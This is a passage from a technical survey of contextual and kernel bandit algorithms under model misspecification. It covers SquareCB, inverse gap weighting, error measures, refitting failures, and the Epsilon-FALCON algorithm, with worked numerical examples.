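The small model has the better bound at 10,000 rounds, even though its error is 50 times as large. At that horizon the rich model's bound exceeds the number of rounds, so it guarantees nothing if rewards lie between 0 and 1. The rich model's bound becomes the better one at about 370,000 rounds. These worst-case bounds omit constants, so the exact crossover means little.

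More features don't always help in the long run either. The loss per round depends on ε√d, so going from 10 features to 100 reduces it only if ε falls by a factor of more than 3.2. *Sharper Guarantees for Misspecified Kernelized Bandit Optimization* (Maran and Szepesvári, 2026) considers a sequence of ever richer feature sets whose error goes to zero. If the error shrinks only as fast as 1/√d, ε√d never gets small, and phased elimination with the wider threshold may keep taking poor actions forever, no matter how many features it has. In ordinary regression, by contrast, adding features as the data grow gives nearly optimal accuracy. The paper leaves open whether there are features for which every algorithm with the standard guarantee has this problem.

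### Kernel models

Some models have infinitely many features, so a bound in terms of d is useless for them. A kernel model uses a function k(a, b) to measure how similar two actions are, and assumes that similar actions have similar rewards. For fertilizer, a natural choice is the squared exponential kernel, exp(−(a − b)²/(2ℓ²)), where ℓ is a length scale. With ℓ = 50 pounds of nitrogen, the similarity is 0.61 between rates of 150 and 200 pounds and 0.14 between rates of 150 and 250 pounds.

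The function class F consists of all functions whose norm, a measure of roughness that depends on the kernel, is at most B. The standard algorithms learn such a function using a Gaussian process, a probability distribution over functions with the kernel as its covariance. After each observation, the process gives a predicted reward and an uncertainty σ(a) for every action. GP-UCB chooses the action that maximizes the prediction plus a multiple of σ(a), as LinUCB does with linear features.

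The maximum information gain γ plays the role of d. It is the most information that T noisy observations can give about the reward function. It is of order d log T for linear functions and (log T)^(p+1) for the squared exponential kernel with p input variables. For the Matérn kernels, which allow rougher functions, it grows like T^(p/(2ν+p)), up to logarithmic factors, where ν is a smoothness parameter.

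Bogunovic and Krause (2021), in *Misspecified Gaussian Process Bandit Optimization*, assume that the true reward function is within ε of some function in F everywhere. They show that errors of this size in t observations shift the prediction at an action by at most a constant times ε√t · σ(a). Adding this amount to GP-UCB's bonus, which requires knowing ε, gives a regret of order

B√(γT) + γ√T + ε√γ · T.

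With a linear kernel, this is again d√T + ε√d · T, up to logarithms. Unlike in linear models, the learner can choose ε to some extent. For many common kernels, including the squared exponential, the class contains a function arbitrarily close to any given continuous reward function if B is large enough. A larger B therefore reduces the model's error but requires more exploration.

If the learner doesn't know ε, the proof for GP-UCB breaks down because it leaves a sum of terms ε√t · σ(a\*), where a\* is the best action, and σ(a\*) may not shrink if the algorithm rarely takes a\* or similar actions. Bogunovic and Krause therefore also propose an elimination algorithm. In each phase, it repeatedly takes the remaining action with the largest σ, then drops the actions that look clearly worse than another. After m rounds, σ is at most of order √(γ/m) at every remaining action, so the possible shift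 ε√m · σ is at most of order ε√γ. The algorithm achieves the same regret as before, up to logarithms, without knowing ε or computing an optimal design.

Some linear regret is unavoidable here too. Bogunovic and Krause place a reward of ε at one unknown point of a cube. No algorithm has any chance of choosing that exact point in a finite number of tries, so every algorithm has regret of order εT.

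This leaves a gap of √γ between their upper and lower bounds. It can't close for all kernels, because linear models are a special case and need the factor √d. But Maran and Szepesvári show that it closes, up to logarithms, for the Matérn kernels and others with similar properties, where the regret is of order

√(γT) + εT.

Their algorithm divides the set of actions into cubes and fits a separate model in each. When a cube has enough observations for its size, the algorithm splits it into smaller ones. Errors in one cube can't affect predictions in another, and no cube has enough data for its errors to build up. The algorithm still requires ε as an input.

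The difference can be large. For a Matérn kernel with ν = 5/2 and five input variables, γ grows like √T, so √γ is about 32 at a million rounds. The older bound's γ√T is then of order T, which makes the bound useless even if the model is exact, while √(γT) is of order T^(3/4). There is little room to improve the √(γT) exploration term. *A General Ω̃(√(Tγ_T)) Lower Bound for Kernel Bandits* (2026) proves that regret of order √(γT/log T) is unavoidable for every non-constant continuous kernel on any closed and bounded set of actions.

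### Turning contextual problems into fixed-action problems

Algorithms that tolerate a small uniform error are also useful when the model is exactly right. In *Contexts can be Cheap*, Hanna, Yang and Fragouli (2022) use them to solve contextual problems with methods for a fixed action set, such as phased elimination. They assume that the contexts come independently from one distribution.

The method treats each rule for choosing actions as a single action. Every coefficient vector θ defines a rule that takes the action with the highest predicted reward under θ. Let g(θ) be the feature vector of the action this rule takes, averaged over all contexts. If the true coefficients are θ\*, the rule's average reward is the inner product of g(θ) and θ\*, which is linear in g(θ). The vectors g(θ) therefore form the fixed action set of an ordinary linear bandit. When the linear bandit algorithm selects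 g(θ), the learner applies the rule for θ to the actual context and passes the reward back to the algorithm.

In a small example by Hanna and colleagues, half of the contexts offer two actions, with features 1 and −1, and the other half offer only the action with feature 1. If θ is positive, the rule always takes the action with feature 1, so g(θ) = 1. If θ is negative, the rule takes −1 half of the time and 1 the other half, so g(θ) = 0. The new problem therefore has two fixed actions, 1 and 0, even though no context offers an action with feature 0. The regrets in the contextual problem and the new problem differ by at most order √T.

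Computing g requires knowing the distribution of contexts. A learner that doesn't know the distribution can estimate g(θ) by averaging over the contexts it has already seen. Because the estimate is slightly wrong, the rewards are no longer exactly linear in the estimated features, so the new problem is slightly misspecified even if the original model is exact. Hanna and colleagues work in phases of doubling length and recompute the estimate after each one, because waiting for a precise estimate before starting to learn would use up most of the rounds.

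By the last phases, the artificial error is of order √(d log T/T), or roughly 0.01 for 10 features and a million rounds. This makes the error term ε√d · T of order d√(T log T), which is no larger than the regret from exploration. Because the learner can calculate the size of this error, it can use phased elimination with the wider threshold and avoid the extra logarithm. The regret is then of order d√(T log T) with high probability, a slight improvement on earlier bounds for contextual linear bandits. If the original model also has a uniform error ε that the learner doesn't know, the regret increases by order ε√d · T log T. These bounds don't cover the example in which LinUCB fails, because its contexts change abruptly halfway through.

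In practice, contexts often depend on earlier ones. *Mixing Makes Markovian Contexts Cheap for Linear Bandits* extends the method to contexts that follow a Markov chain, where the next context depends only on the current one and not on the learner's actions. Recent rewards then contain information about the current context, so the average reward of a rule is no longer the one predicted from g(θ). To correct for this, the learner holds back each reward for a number of rounds of order log(T)/(1 − β) before passing it to the linear algorithm, where β is between 0 and 1 and describes how slowly the chain's dependence on its past fades. The remaining error is at most a constant times 1/T. When the learner also has to estimate g, the main term of the regret is d√(T log T/(1 − β)).

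The paper also tests the algorithms on data from microphones that recorded a vehicle driving around a site of about 10,000 square metres. In each round the learner selected a group of microphones and received a higher reward if they were close to the vehicle. The true reward was not linear in the learned features, so the model was misspecified. The new algorithms had more regret than LinUCB at first, partly because of the delay, but less by the end. In theory, with β at about 0.8, not knowing the distribution of contexts multiplies the leading regret term by only about 2.2. However, the recording lasted about 20 minutes and the experiment looped it to fill all the rounds, so the later rounds contain no new vehicle movements.

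## Error averaged over the contexts that occur

The uniform error depends on the worst context, however rare that context is. If a news site's model works for almost every visitor but fails badly for one unusual kind, ε is large even if no such visitor ever arrives. In *Adapting to Misspecification in Contextual Bandits*, Foster and colleagues instead average the error over the contexts that actually occur:

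ε_T = min over f in F of √( (1/T) Σₜ maxₐ (f(xₜ, a) − μ(xₜ, a))² ).

The maximum is over the actions available in round t, and the same function f must be used in all T rounds. This average error is never larger than the uniform error, because the function that attains the uniform error is wrong by at most ε at every action in every context. Each term in the sum is therefore at most ε², and so is their average.

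The average error can be much smaller than the uniform error. Suppose that rewards lie between 0 and 1, and that the best function in F is exactly right in 99% of rounds but wrong by 0.5 at some action in the other 1%. The uniform error is 0.5, while the average error is √(0.01 × 0.25) = 0.05. SquareCB loses order ε_T√K per round to model error. For K = 4, ignoring constants, the guarantee is 1.0 per round with the uniform error and 0.1 with the average error. A guarantee of 1.0 is vacuous because no learner can lose more than that per round.

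| Share of rounds with an error of 0.5 | Uniform error | Average error | Guaranteed loss per round, K = 4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 0.5 | 0.5 | 1.0 |
| 10% | 0.5 | 0.16 | 0.32 |
| 1% | 0.5 | 0.05 | 0.1 |
| 0.01% | 0.5 | 0.005 | 0.01 |

Because the definition squares the errors before averaging them, making the bad contexts 100 times rarer reduces ε_T only by a factor of 10. A learner that knew the best function f would do better than the table suggests. With bad contexts in 1% of rounds, it would lose at most 2 × 0.5 in each of those rounds and nothing in the others, for an average of at most 0.01 per round. But f is again hard to find. A function that is right in the bad 1% of rounds but wrong by 0.05 in all the others has almost the same mean squared error as f, about 0.0025, so a least-squares fit may end up closer to that function than to f.

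The two definitions can also favour different functions. Suppose an action's reward is 0 for 99% of visitors and 1 for the rest, and F contains only constants. The constant 0.5 has the smallest uniform error, with an error of 0.5 for every visitor, while 0.01 has the smallest average error, about 0.1.

### Online regression oracles

The learner can't find f by minimizing the average error directly, because it sees the reward of only one action per round. It uses an online regression oracle instead. In each round, the oracle predicts the reward ŷₜ of the chosen action and then sees the actual reward rₜ. Foster and Rakhlin (2020), in *Beyond UCB*, require that for every sequence of contexts, actions and rewards,

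Σₜ (ŷₜ − rₜ)² − min over f in F of Σₜ (f(xₜ, aₜ) − rₜ)² ≤ R.

The oracle's total squared error may exceed that of the best function in F by at most R. This condition compares the oracle only with functions in F, so an oracle can satisfy it even if every function in F is wrong.

Good oracles exist for many classes. For a finite class, the oracle can give each function a weight that falls exponentially with its squared error so far, and use these weights to combine the functions' predictions. This achieves R = 2 log|F|, or about 28 for a million functions. For linear functions of d features, a variant of least squares has R of about d log(T/d), which is 216 for 20 features and a million rounds. Online gradient descent, which makes a small correction to the coefficients after each reward, is faster to compute and has R of order √T regardless of d. With this oracle, the bandit algorithm's regret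 grows like T^(3/4) instead of √T, even under realizability.

### Inverse gap weighting

SquareCB turns the oracle's predictions into probabilities with a rule now known as inverse gap weighting, which Abe and Long proposed in 1999. Each round has four steps.

1. The oracle predicts a reward ŷ(a) for each of the K actions in the current context.
2. The learner finds the action b with the highest prediction.
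3. It gives every other action a the probability 1/(K + γ(ŷ(b) − ŷ(a))), and b gets the remaining probability.
4. It draws an action at random from this distribution, observes the reward and passes the result to the oracle.

The exploration parameter γ controls how strongly the predicted gaps affect the learner's action probabilities. For three actions with predicted rewards of 0.6, 0.5 and 0.2, the probabilities are as follows.

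| γ | Prediction 0.6 | Prediction 0.5 | Prediction 0.2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 33.3% | 33.3% | 33.3% |
| 20 | 70.9% | 20.0% | 9.1% |
| 200 | 94.4% | 4.3% | 1.2% |

With γ = 20, the second action, whose predicted gap is 0.1, has probability 1/(3 + 20 × 0.1) = 20%. A larger γ means less exploration. An action's probability times its predicted gap is always less than 1/γ, so according to the oracle's predictions, exploration reduces expected reward by at most (K − 1)/γ per round.

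SquareCB gives every action a positive probability in every round, and that probability depends only on the current predictions and γ. Unlike LinUCB, it has no confidence set that could shrink around the wrong coefficients.

### From squared error to regret

The analysis rests on an inequality for a single round. Let f(a) be any rewards for the K actions, and let a\* be the best action under f. Foster and Rakhlin prove that

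f(a\*) − E f(a) ≤ 2K/γ + (γ/4) · E (ŷ(a) − f(a))²,

where E is the average over the learner's random choice of action. If the oracle predicts accurately at the actions the learner takes, the learner's regret must therefore be small. In their monograph, Foster and Rakhlin develop this idea into a general design principle, which they call estimation to decisions.

The difficult case is the one where the oracle underestimates the best action. Suppose its prediction for a\* is too low by e, and is lower than the prediction for b by u. The learner still takes a\* with probability p = 1/(K + γu), so this error contributes pe² to the mean squared error. The inequality between arithmetic and geometric means gives

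e ≤ (γ/4) · pe² + 1/(γp) = (γ/4) · pe² + K/γ + u.

The true reward of a\* exceeds the predicted reward of b by e − u, so the two u's cancel. The learner explores a\* less when the predicted gap of a\* is larger, but the oracle's error must then also be larger for a\* to be the best action. Inverse gap weighting balances these two effects. The predicted regret from exploration and any overestimates at the other actions account for the remaining K/γ and the rest of the squared error.

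The next step is to add up the rounds, taking f to be the function that attains ε_T. Misspecification enters in two places. First, measuring regret with f instead of the true rewards changes it by at most twice the largest error in each round, or 2ε_T·T in total. Second, the oracle's guarantee is about its distance from the observed rewards, while the inequality needs its distance from f. The two are related by

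(ŷ − f)² = (ŷ − r)² − (f − r)² + 2(r − f)(ŷ − f).

The first two terms on the right sum to at most R. Under realizability the last term is zero on average, because the noisy reward r has mean f. Otherwise it has mean 2(μ − f)(ŷ − f), which is at most 2(μ − f)² + (ŷ − f)²/2. The first part adds up to at most 2ε_T²T over all rounds, and the second is half of the quantity on the left. Solving for that quantity shows that the total expected squared distance from f is at most 2R + 4ε_T²T. The regret is therefore at most

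2KT/γ + γR/2 + γε_T²T + 2ε_T·T.

This bound contains only averages of the largest error or its square, so the average error can replace the uniform error. The contexts may follow any pattern, but they can't depend on the learner's choices, because f must be the same function whatever the learner does.

### Why a known error should cap γ

If the model is exact, the best choice is γ = 2√(KT/R), which grows with T, so the learner explores less over a longer horizon. If the model is misspecified, this choice would make the term γε_T²T grow like T^(3/2). For four actions, a class of a million functions and a million rounds, γ is about 756. With ε_T = 0.05, the error term alone is about 1.9 million, more than the total reward available.

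Suppose the oracle predicts that an action is 0.1 worse than the best one. With γ = 756, the learner takes this action in only 1.3% of rounds. The prediction could be wrong by 0.45 and still add only about 0.0025 to the mean squared error. The best function in F can have at least that much error, so the oracle may never correct the mistake.

If the learner knows ε_T, it can choose

γ = 2√( KT/(R + 2ε_T²T) ),

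which never exceeds √(2K)/ε_T. In the example, γ is about 56, and the learner takes the same action in about 10% of rounds. An error of 0.16 in its prediction is now enough to add 0.0025 to the mean squared error. The regret is then at most

2√(KTR) + 5ε_T√K·T.

Foster and Rakhlin proved this bound for the uniform error, and Foster and colleagues obtained a bound of the same order for the average error. In the example, the four terms of the regret bound add up to about 384,000, or 0.38 per round. This is weaker than the 0.1 obtained by ignoring constants, but a uniform error of 0.5 would still make the bound vacuous.

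The factor √K accounts for the possibility that all the error falls on one action. If the learner takes K actions equally often and the mean squared error is ε², the prediction for that one action is wrong by ε√K. The complexity of the class affects only R, so the misspecification term has the same form for linear models, decision trees and neural networks. For linear models, √K is also smaller than the √d of earlier bounds if there are fewer actions than features. With four articles and 100 features, the factor is 2 instead of 10.

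The learner can't calculate ε_T from its data because it doesn't observe the errors at the actions it didn't take. Foster and colleagues deal with an unknown error by combining several copies of the algorithm, each with a different cap on γ.

### What the average leaves out

The bound is still linear in T if ε_T stays above a positive constant. This usually happens when contexts come independently from one distribution, because the share of bad contexts settles at a fixed value. The bound is sublinear only if ε_T goes to zero. If the model is wrong by 0.5 in N rounds and exact in all others, ε_T = 0.5√(N/T) and the error term is of order √(KNT), which is sublinear as long as N grows more slowly than T. With four actions and 100 bad rounds out of a million, the error term is about 10,000, ignoring constants.

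The definition also takes the largest error over actions in each context before averaging over contexts. Suppose a model is exact for three of four articles but wrong by 0.5 about the fourth for every visitor. Its average error is 0.5, even if the fourth article is so bad that no reasonable algorithm would display it. A definition that also averages over actions can give a smaller error.

With a fixed action set and no contexts, the largest error is the same in every round, so ε_T equals ε. The farmer who chooses among the same six nitrogen rates each season therefore gains nothing from the new definition. The lower bound from the hidden reward also still applies, with ε_T in place of ε.

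### Large and infinite action sets

Inverse gap weighting has to give every action some probability, which makes it useless if there are millions of them. Foster and colleagues found a way to generalize it by asking which probabilities minimize the worst possible value of

f(a\*) − E f(a) − (γ/4) · E (ŷ(a) − f(a))²

over all reward functions f. Inverse gap weighting solves this problem only approximately. The exact solution is the distribution p that maximizes

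E ŷ(a) + (1/γ) Σₐ log p(a).

The second term is called a log-barrier because it goes to minus infinity as the probability of any action goes to zero. The solution is p(a) = 1/(λ + γ(ŷ(b) − ŷ(a))) for every action, including b, where λ makes the probabilities add up to one. In the example with three actions and γ = 20, λ is about 1.61 and the probabilities are 62%, 28% and 10%, compared with 71%, 20% and 9% under inverse gap weighting. The worst-case value improves modestly, from 2K/γ to (K − 1)/γ.

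The log-barrier form also works when each action is a vector of d features and its predicted reward is linear in that vector. The coefficients may depend on the context in any way that F allows. Foster and colleagues replace the sum of logarithms with the logarithm of a determinant,

E ŷ(a) + (1/γ) log det Cov(a),

where Cov(a) is the covariance matrix of the random action's features. The determinant is zero if the chosen actions don't vary in some direction, so the learner has to explore every direction but not every action. If all predictions are equal, only the determinant matters, and the problem is closely related to finding the optimal designs used in phased elimination. A larger γ moves the design toward actions with high predicted rewards.

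The worst-case value is now at most d/γ. With a cap on γ of order √d/ε_T, the regret is of order

√(dTR) + ε_T√d·T,

with no dependence on the number of actions. For linear models, the first term is d√T up to logarithms. The computation still takes time proportional to the number of available actions in each round.

Foster and colleagues show that d can be replaced by the average number of directions in which the actions in a round differ. On a news website, each action's vector might consist of 100 features of the visitor followed by 10 features of the article. The visitor's features are the same for all articles in a round, so the actions differ in at most 10 directions. The factor √d then falls from √110 ≈ 10.5 to at most √10 ≈ 3.2. The oracle's R may still depend on all 110 features.

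### Rewards that drift

These algorithms can also give sublinear regret when the rewards change over time. *Dynamic Regret for Non-Stationary Linear Bandits via Misspecification Reductions* (Hu, Yao and colleagues, 2026) studies linear models whose true coefficients drift from round to round. It measures dynamic regret, which compares the learner with the best action under the current coefficients. Any fixed coefficient vector is eventually wrong, but its error is small over a short period.

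Their algorithm divides the rounds into blocks of length n and starts afresh in each. It treats the drift within a block as misspecification. If the coefficients at the start of the block serve as the model, the uniform error is at most a constant times the drift within the block. Ignoring d and other constants, the regret in one block is √n plus n times that block's drift. Summing over T/n blocks gives

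T/√n + nP,

where P is the total drift over all rounds. Short blocks require more relearning, while long blocks have larger model errors. The best length is n = (T/P)^(2/3), and the regret is then of order T^(2/3)P^(1/3), which matches the known lower bound up to logarithms. For a million rounds and a total drift of 1, this means 100 blocks of 10,000 rounds and a regret of about 10,000. Earlier bounds for changing action sets were of order T^(3/4)P^(1/4), or about 32,000.

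The learner needs to know P to choose the block length, but it does not need to know how the drift is spread over the blocks. The available actions may depend on what the learner did before, as when a website limits how often a visitor sees the same advertisement. The drift must not depend on the learner's actions.

### Offline oracles

SquareCB updates its oracle after every round, while most statistical software fits a model to a whole batch of data. *Taming the Monster Every Context* (2026) gives an algorithm, Offline Estimation to Decisions (OE2D), that needs only an offline oracle, which fits batches in this way, provided the contexts are drawn independently from one distribution. OE2D works in phases that double in length. At the start of each phase, it fits a function in F to the previous phase's data and uses that function's predictions until the phase ends. A million rounds require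 about 20 fits, or only about five under a different schedule that can be used if T is known in advance.

Within a phase, the algorithm chooses a distribution over actions that has a high predicted reward but also covers the other actions well. With K separate actions, each action then has a probability of at least 1/(K + γ · gap), where the gap is how far its predicted reward falls below the highest predicted reward. This is the inverse gap weighting formula again, derived here from an argument about data coverage. The paper proves more generally that any distribution that works for an offline oracle in this way also works for an online one, up to lower-order terms.

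For a finite class F with uniform error ε, the regret is of order

√(DT log|F|) + ε√D·T,

up to logarithms. D equals K for separate actions and d for rewards that are linear in the action's features. The bound also covers smoothed regret, which compares the learner only with distributions that spread their probability over at least a share h of the actions. In that case D = 1/h. With a million actions and h = 1%, √D is 10 instead of 1,000, and a reward hidden at a single action hardly matters, because the benchmark takes that action at most once in 10,000 rounds.

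The algorithm therefore improves on SquareCB in computation and in the choice of oracle, but the regret due to misspecification has the same form. Setting γ also requires knowing ε. The uniform error may not be essential, because the proof bounds the regret separately for each context before averaging and would probably still work with a separate error for each context.

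## Squared error and the distribution it is averaged over

The average error still counts the worst action in every context, so it is 0.5 for the model that is wrong by 0.5 about the fourth of four articles and exact for the others. In *Tractable contextual bandits beyond realizability*, Krishnamurthy and colleagues average over the actions as well. They assume that contexts come independently from one distribution and define

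b = min over f in F of E[ (f(x, a) − μ(x, a))² ],

where every action a is equally likely. For the four articles, b is 0.25/4 = 0.0625, and its square root is 0.25.

Ordinary least squares minimizes this error on randomized data. If a website displayed articles at random for long enough and fitted a model to the clicks, the model's mean squared error, excluding noise, would approach b. But a bandit algorithm explores less as it learns, so its data come mostly from the actions it prefers. Under a different distribution of actions, the same function can have a much larger error, and a different function can fit best.

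### The worst distribution of actions

Let f_u be the function in F that attains b. One way to allow for every distribution of actions is to keep f_u and take its largest squared error in each context:

B_fix = E[ maxₐ (f_u(x, a) − μ(x, a))² ].

The largest of K squared errors is at most their sum, which is K times their mean, so B_fix ≤ Kb. The four articles attain this bound, since B_fix is 0.25 and b is 0.0625. Averaging over actions does not improve the worst case here, because a learner could end up displaying the fourth article in every round. Krishnamurthy and colleagues also show, by the same argument that gave 2ε for the uniform error, that a learner who always takes the action with the highest prediction under f_u loses at most 2√B_fix per round.

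In a second paper, Krishnamurthy, Hadad and Athey (2021), in *Adapting to Misspecification in Contextual Bandits with Offline Regression Oracles*, use a smaller quantity,

B = max over p of min over f in F of E[ (f(x, a) − μ(x, a))² ],

where a follows the distribution p(a|x). Here the distribution comes first, and each distribution may have its own best function.

A small example shows how much the order can matter. Suppose there are ten actions and no context, and F contains ten functions, each wrong by 0.5 at a different action and exact at the other nine. If we fix a function first, a distribution that always takes its bad action gives a squared error of 0.25. If we fix the distribution first, at least one action has a probability of 10% or less, and the function that is wrong there has a squared error of at most 0.025. So B is a tenth of the value that the opposite order gives. B suits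 a learner that refits its model whenever its behaviour changes, because it only needs a function that fits its current data.

For convex classes, such as all linear functions, the order alone makes no difference. A minimax theorem then gives the same value both ways, provided that p can be any distribution. But the definition of B also restricts p to distributions that depend on the context only through the predictions of some function in F, which can make B smaller still. If ε now stands for the average error over the distribution of contexts, the measures satisfy

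b ≤ B ≤ ε² ≤ B_fix ≤ Kb.

### A perfect fit that leads to the wrong action

Even when b is small, a learner's own choices can hurt its performance. Krishnamurthy and colleagues show this with a family of two-action problems with a parameter θ between 0 and 0.05. The context x is uniform between 0 and 1, and F contains all functions that are a straight line in x for each action.

Action 1 has a reward of 0.1 for x up to 1 − θ and a reward of 1 above that. The reward of action 2 is linear in x. It is 1 at x = 0 and falls to meet f_u's line for action 1 at x = 1 − θ. For θ = 0.05, f_u predicts about 0.017 + 0.257x for action 1, the reward of action 2 is about 1 − 0.779x, and both equal 0.26 at x = 0.95. The best policy is to take action 2 up to 0.95 and action 1 beyond it. A learner who follows f_u does this, because the two lines cross where the best action changes.

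The uniform error is 0.45 for every θ, because a straight line can't follow the jump from 0.1 to 1 and must be wrong by at least 0.45 just before or just after it. The squared error is much smaller. A model that predicts 0.1 for action 1 everywhere is wrong by 0.9 in a fraction θ of contexts, and the model of action 2 is exact, so b is at most 0.81θ/2, which is less than θ/2. Since all the error is at action 1, B and B_fix both equal 2b.

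Now suppose the learner has found the best policy and refits its model to data from that policy alone. In these data, action 1 appears only for x above 1 − θ, where its reward is always 1, so the fitted line for action 1 is the constant 1. The line for action 2 is still exact. The new model has zero error on the data, but it predicts that action 1 is better than action 2 in every context, so a learner that follows it always takes action 1.

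For x below 1 − θ, the resulting loss is the reward of action 2 minus 0.1. This loss falls linearly from 0.9 to a positive value, so it averages at least 0.45. These contexts make up at least 95% of the total, so the loss per round is at least 0.95 × 0.45 = 0.4275. The exact values are as follows.

| θ | b | Uniform error | Loss per round after refitting |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 0.0165 | 0.45 | 0.50 |
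| 0.01 | 0.0039 | 0.45 | 0.46 |
| 0.001 | 0.0004 | 0.45 | 0.45 |

As θ shrinks, b goes to zero but the loss does not. More data from the same policy would only make the learner more certain of the wrong model. Krishnamurthy and colleagues point out that LinUCB's confidence set narrows around that wrong model. The posterior in Thompson sampling also narrows around it. In each round, Thompson sampling draws a model from its posterior and takes the action that is best under that model.

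This calculation covers a single refit on data from one policy. A running algorithm may still have older data, and it gets new data once its policy changes.

### LinUCB and FALCON+ on a step function

Krishnamurthy and colleagues simulated a similar problem in both papers. The context x is again uniform between 0 and 1. Action 1 has a reward of 0 when x is at most 0.5 and 1 when x is higher, while action 2 always has a reward of 0.5. With uniformly random actions, the best straight line for action 1 is −0.25 + 1.5x. This line crosses 0.5 at x = 0.5, so the best linear model again leads to the best policy. The model's squared error b is about 0.031.

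In the first paper, LinUCB updated its model after every 100 observations. After a few hundred observations, the model was close to the best linear one and regret was small. LinUCB then took action 1 almost only when x was above 0.5, where its reward is 1. Fitting these observations moved the line for action 1 up toward a constant 1, and the regret per round, averaged over 100 simulations, began to rise again. A learner that always took action 1 would have a regret of 0.25 per round.

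The second paper reports 50 simulations of FALCON+, an algorithm by Simchi-Levi and Xu that combines inverse gap weighting with an offline regression oracle. Epoch m starts at round 2^m, and in each epoch the algorithm uses a model fitted only to the previous epoch's data. Average regret across the simulations first fell and then rose, as with LinUCB, but individual runs swung between very low and very high regret.

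The shifting data cause this. For roughly the first seven epochs, FALCON+ chooses almost at random, and its fitted lines are close to the best ones. In epoch 8 (rounds 256 to 511), it exploits this model and acts almost optimally, which makes the data so one-sided that the model for epoch 9 is badly wrong. Its mistakes in epoch 9 include taking action 1 in contexts where that action's reward is 0. This provides the data that epoch 8 lacked, so the model for epoch 10 is good again. By then FALCON+ explores even less, and the cycle repeats.

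These simulations cover one simple problem, but they show that a decline in regret over the first few hundred rounds is no evidence that it will stay low. Following the usual advice to explore less as data accumulate causes the failure.

### Two stable policies, both bad

An algorithm can also settle on different estimates and action probabilities in different runs. Guo and Xu (2025), in *Statistical Inference for Misspecified Contextual Bandits*, give an example in which the context x is −4 or 1 with equal probability. One action has a mean reward of 1/2 and the other has 1/12, whatever the context. The learner's model nevertheless predicts a reward proportional to x, with one slope per action and no intercept. Guo and Xu modified LinUCB so that every action kept a probability of at least 1%, then ran it 2,500 times for 10,000 rounds each. The final slopes and action probabilities each clustered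 around two different values.

Guo and Xu attribute this to feedback between the model and the choice of actions, and arithmetic confirms it. Suppose the learner takes the better action mostly when x = −4 and the worse one mostly when x = 1. The slope for the better action is then about −1/8, which predicts a reward of −1/8 at x = 1. The slope for the worse action is about 1/12, which predicts −1/3 at x = −4. Each action has the higher predicted reward at the value of x where the learner already mostly takes it, so the policy doesn't change. The reverse assignment is also stable. In both cases the learner takes the worse action about half the time and loses about 0.21 per round, while an algorithm that ignored x would soon take the better action almost always.

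Guo and Xu mainly study what researchers can infer from such data after an experiment. Weighting each observation by the inverse of its action's probability still gives consistent estimates. But if the policy differs from run to run, the estimates no longer follow a normal distribution, so standard confidence intervals are invalid. Guo and Xu therefore recommend policies that change smoothly with the estimates, such as choosing each action with probability proportional to the exponential of its scaled predicted reward, with enough smoothing. A policy converges if the statistics it uses converge to a point where the policy is continuous in them. Taking the action with the highest value is discontinuous wherever two actions tie for the highest value. A policy that converges can still have high regret, because its limit may not be a good policy.

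### Why least squares allows this

The same problem occurs in supervised learning when the training and test data have different distributions. Amortila, Cao and Krishnamurthy (2024), in *Mitigating Covariate Shift in Misspecified Regression with Applications to Reinforcement Learning*, assume that no input is more than C times as likely in the test data as in the training data. If F has a uniform error of ε, some function in F has a mean squared error of at most ε² on both distributions. But least squares can choose a function whose test error is almost Cε², even with unlimited training data.

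The construction uses two functions. For ε = 0.1 and C = 25, the good function is wrong by 0.1 everywhere, so its mean squared error is 0.01. The bad function is exact on 96% of the training data and wrong by slightly less than 0.5 on the other 4%, so its mean squared error is just below 0.01. Least squares therefore selects the bad function. If all the test data come from that 4%, the bad function's mean squared error is just below 0.25, while the good function's is still 0.01.

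In a bandit problem, the test distribution comes from the policy the learner wants to evaluate, and the training distribution is the one that produced the learner's data. If the data come from uniformly random actions, the ratio C is at most K, which is the factor in B_fix ≤ Kb. If the learner takes an action with probability p, the ratio can be as large as 1/p. In the family with parameter θ, the learner never takes action 1 for most values of x, so no finite C exists.

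Amortila and colleagues propose disagreement-based regression as an alternative to least squares. It compares every pair of functions f and g, using only the observations where their predictions differ by at least 3ε, and chooses the f whose worst comparison with any g is best. In the example, the 3ε threshold is 0.3. The two functions differ by only 0.1 on the 96% of observations where the bad function is exact, so those observations don't count. They differ by almost 0.4 or more on the remaining 4%, where the good function clearly fits better.

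With n observations, the method's test error is at most 17ε² plus a term of order C log|F|/n. The factor C now multiplies only the second term, which goes to zero as n grows. But Amortila and colleagues don't know how to compute the estimate efficiently, because the restriction to disagreements makes the optimization problem non-convex.

The guarantee also requires a small uniform error. If misspecification means squared error on the training data, no method that must choose a function from F can avoid the factor C. Suppose F contains only the bad function. Its squared error on the training data is about 0.01, but the learner has no better function to choose for the test data. A small squared error under one distribution is therefore a weaker assumption than a small uniform error, and no regression method can make up for the difference. A bandit learner can instead control the distribution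 of its data.

### Epsilon-FALCON: reserving some rounds for random actions

Epsilon-FALCON, the algorithm in the first paper by Krishnamurthy and colleagues, chooses actions uniformly at random in a share η of the rounds. It runs in epochs that double in length, each with four steps.

1. For most of the epoch, it chooses actions by inverse gap weighting, using the current model.
2. For the last share η of the epoch, it chooses actions uniformly at random.
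3. It forms the set of all functions in F whose squared error on the random data is close to the smallest possible. The margin is chosen so that f_u is very likely to be in this set.
4. Among the functions in this set, it picks the one that best fits the data from the first step and uses it as the model for the next epoch.

The third step prevents the failure seen in the simulations. On the step function, the constant 1 fits the data from a good policy perfectly, but when actions are random its mean squared error for action 1 is 0.5, compared with 0.0625 for the line −0.25 + 1.5x. With enough random data, the constant drops out of the set. The set shrinks around f_u over time, so the fitted model must approach f_u however one-sided the other data are.

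The data from the first step still matter because there are many more of them and they measure how well a model predicts at the actions the learner takes. As a result, the regret from exploration has the same order as under realizability.

For a convex class of linear functions with d parameters, the regret is of order

√(KTd) + KT√(b/√η) + ηT,

up to logarithms. The second term is the cost of misspecification, and the third is the cost of the random actions. A larger η reduces the second but raises the third. The two are equal when η is K^(4/5)b^(2/5), and the regret is then of order

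√(KTd) + K^(4/5)b^(2/5)·T.

For the problem with θ = 0.001, this choice makes about 7.6% of the actions random, and the guaranteed bound on the loss from misspecification is about 0.076 per round, ignoring constants. The learner that refitted to its own data lost 0.45.

Choosing η in this way requires at least a rough knowledge of b. The random rounds provide relevant data, and Krishnamurthy and colleagues suggest estimating b in future work. The algorithm also requires F to be convex, which ensures that f_u is essentially unique and that the set in the third step shrinks around a single function. Convexity also makes the fourth step practical, because the constrained problem reduces to a short series of ordinary weighted regressions in which the algorithm adjusts the relative weight of the random data until the constraint holds.

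### Regret of order √(KB)·T

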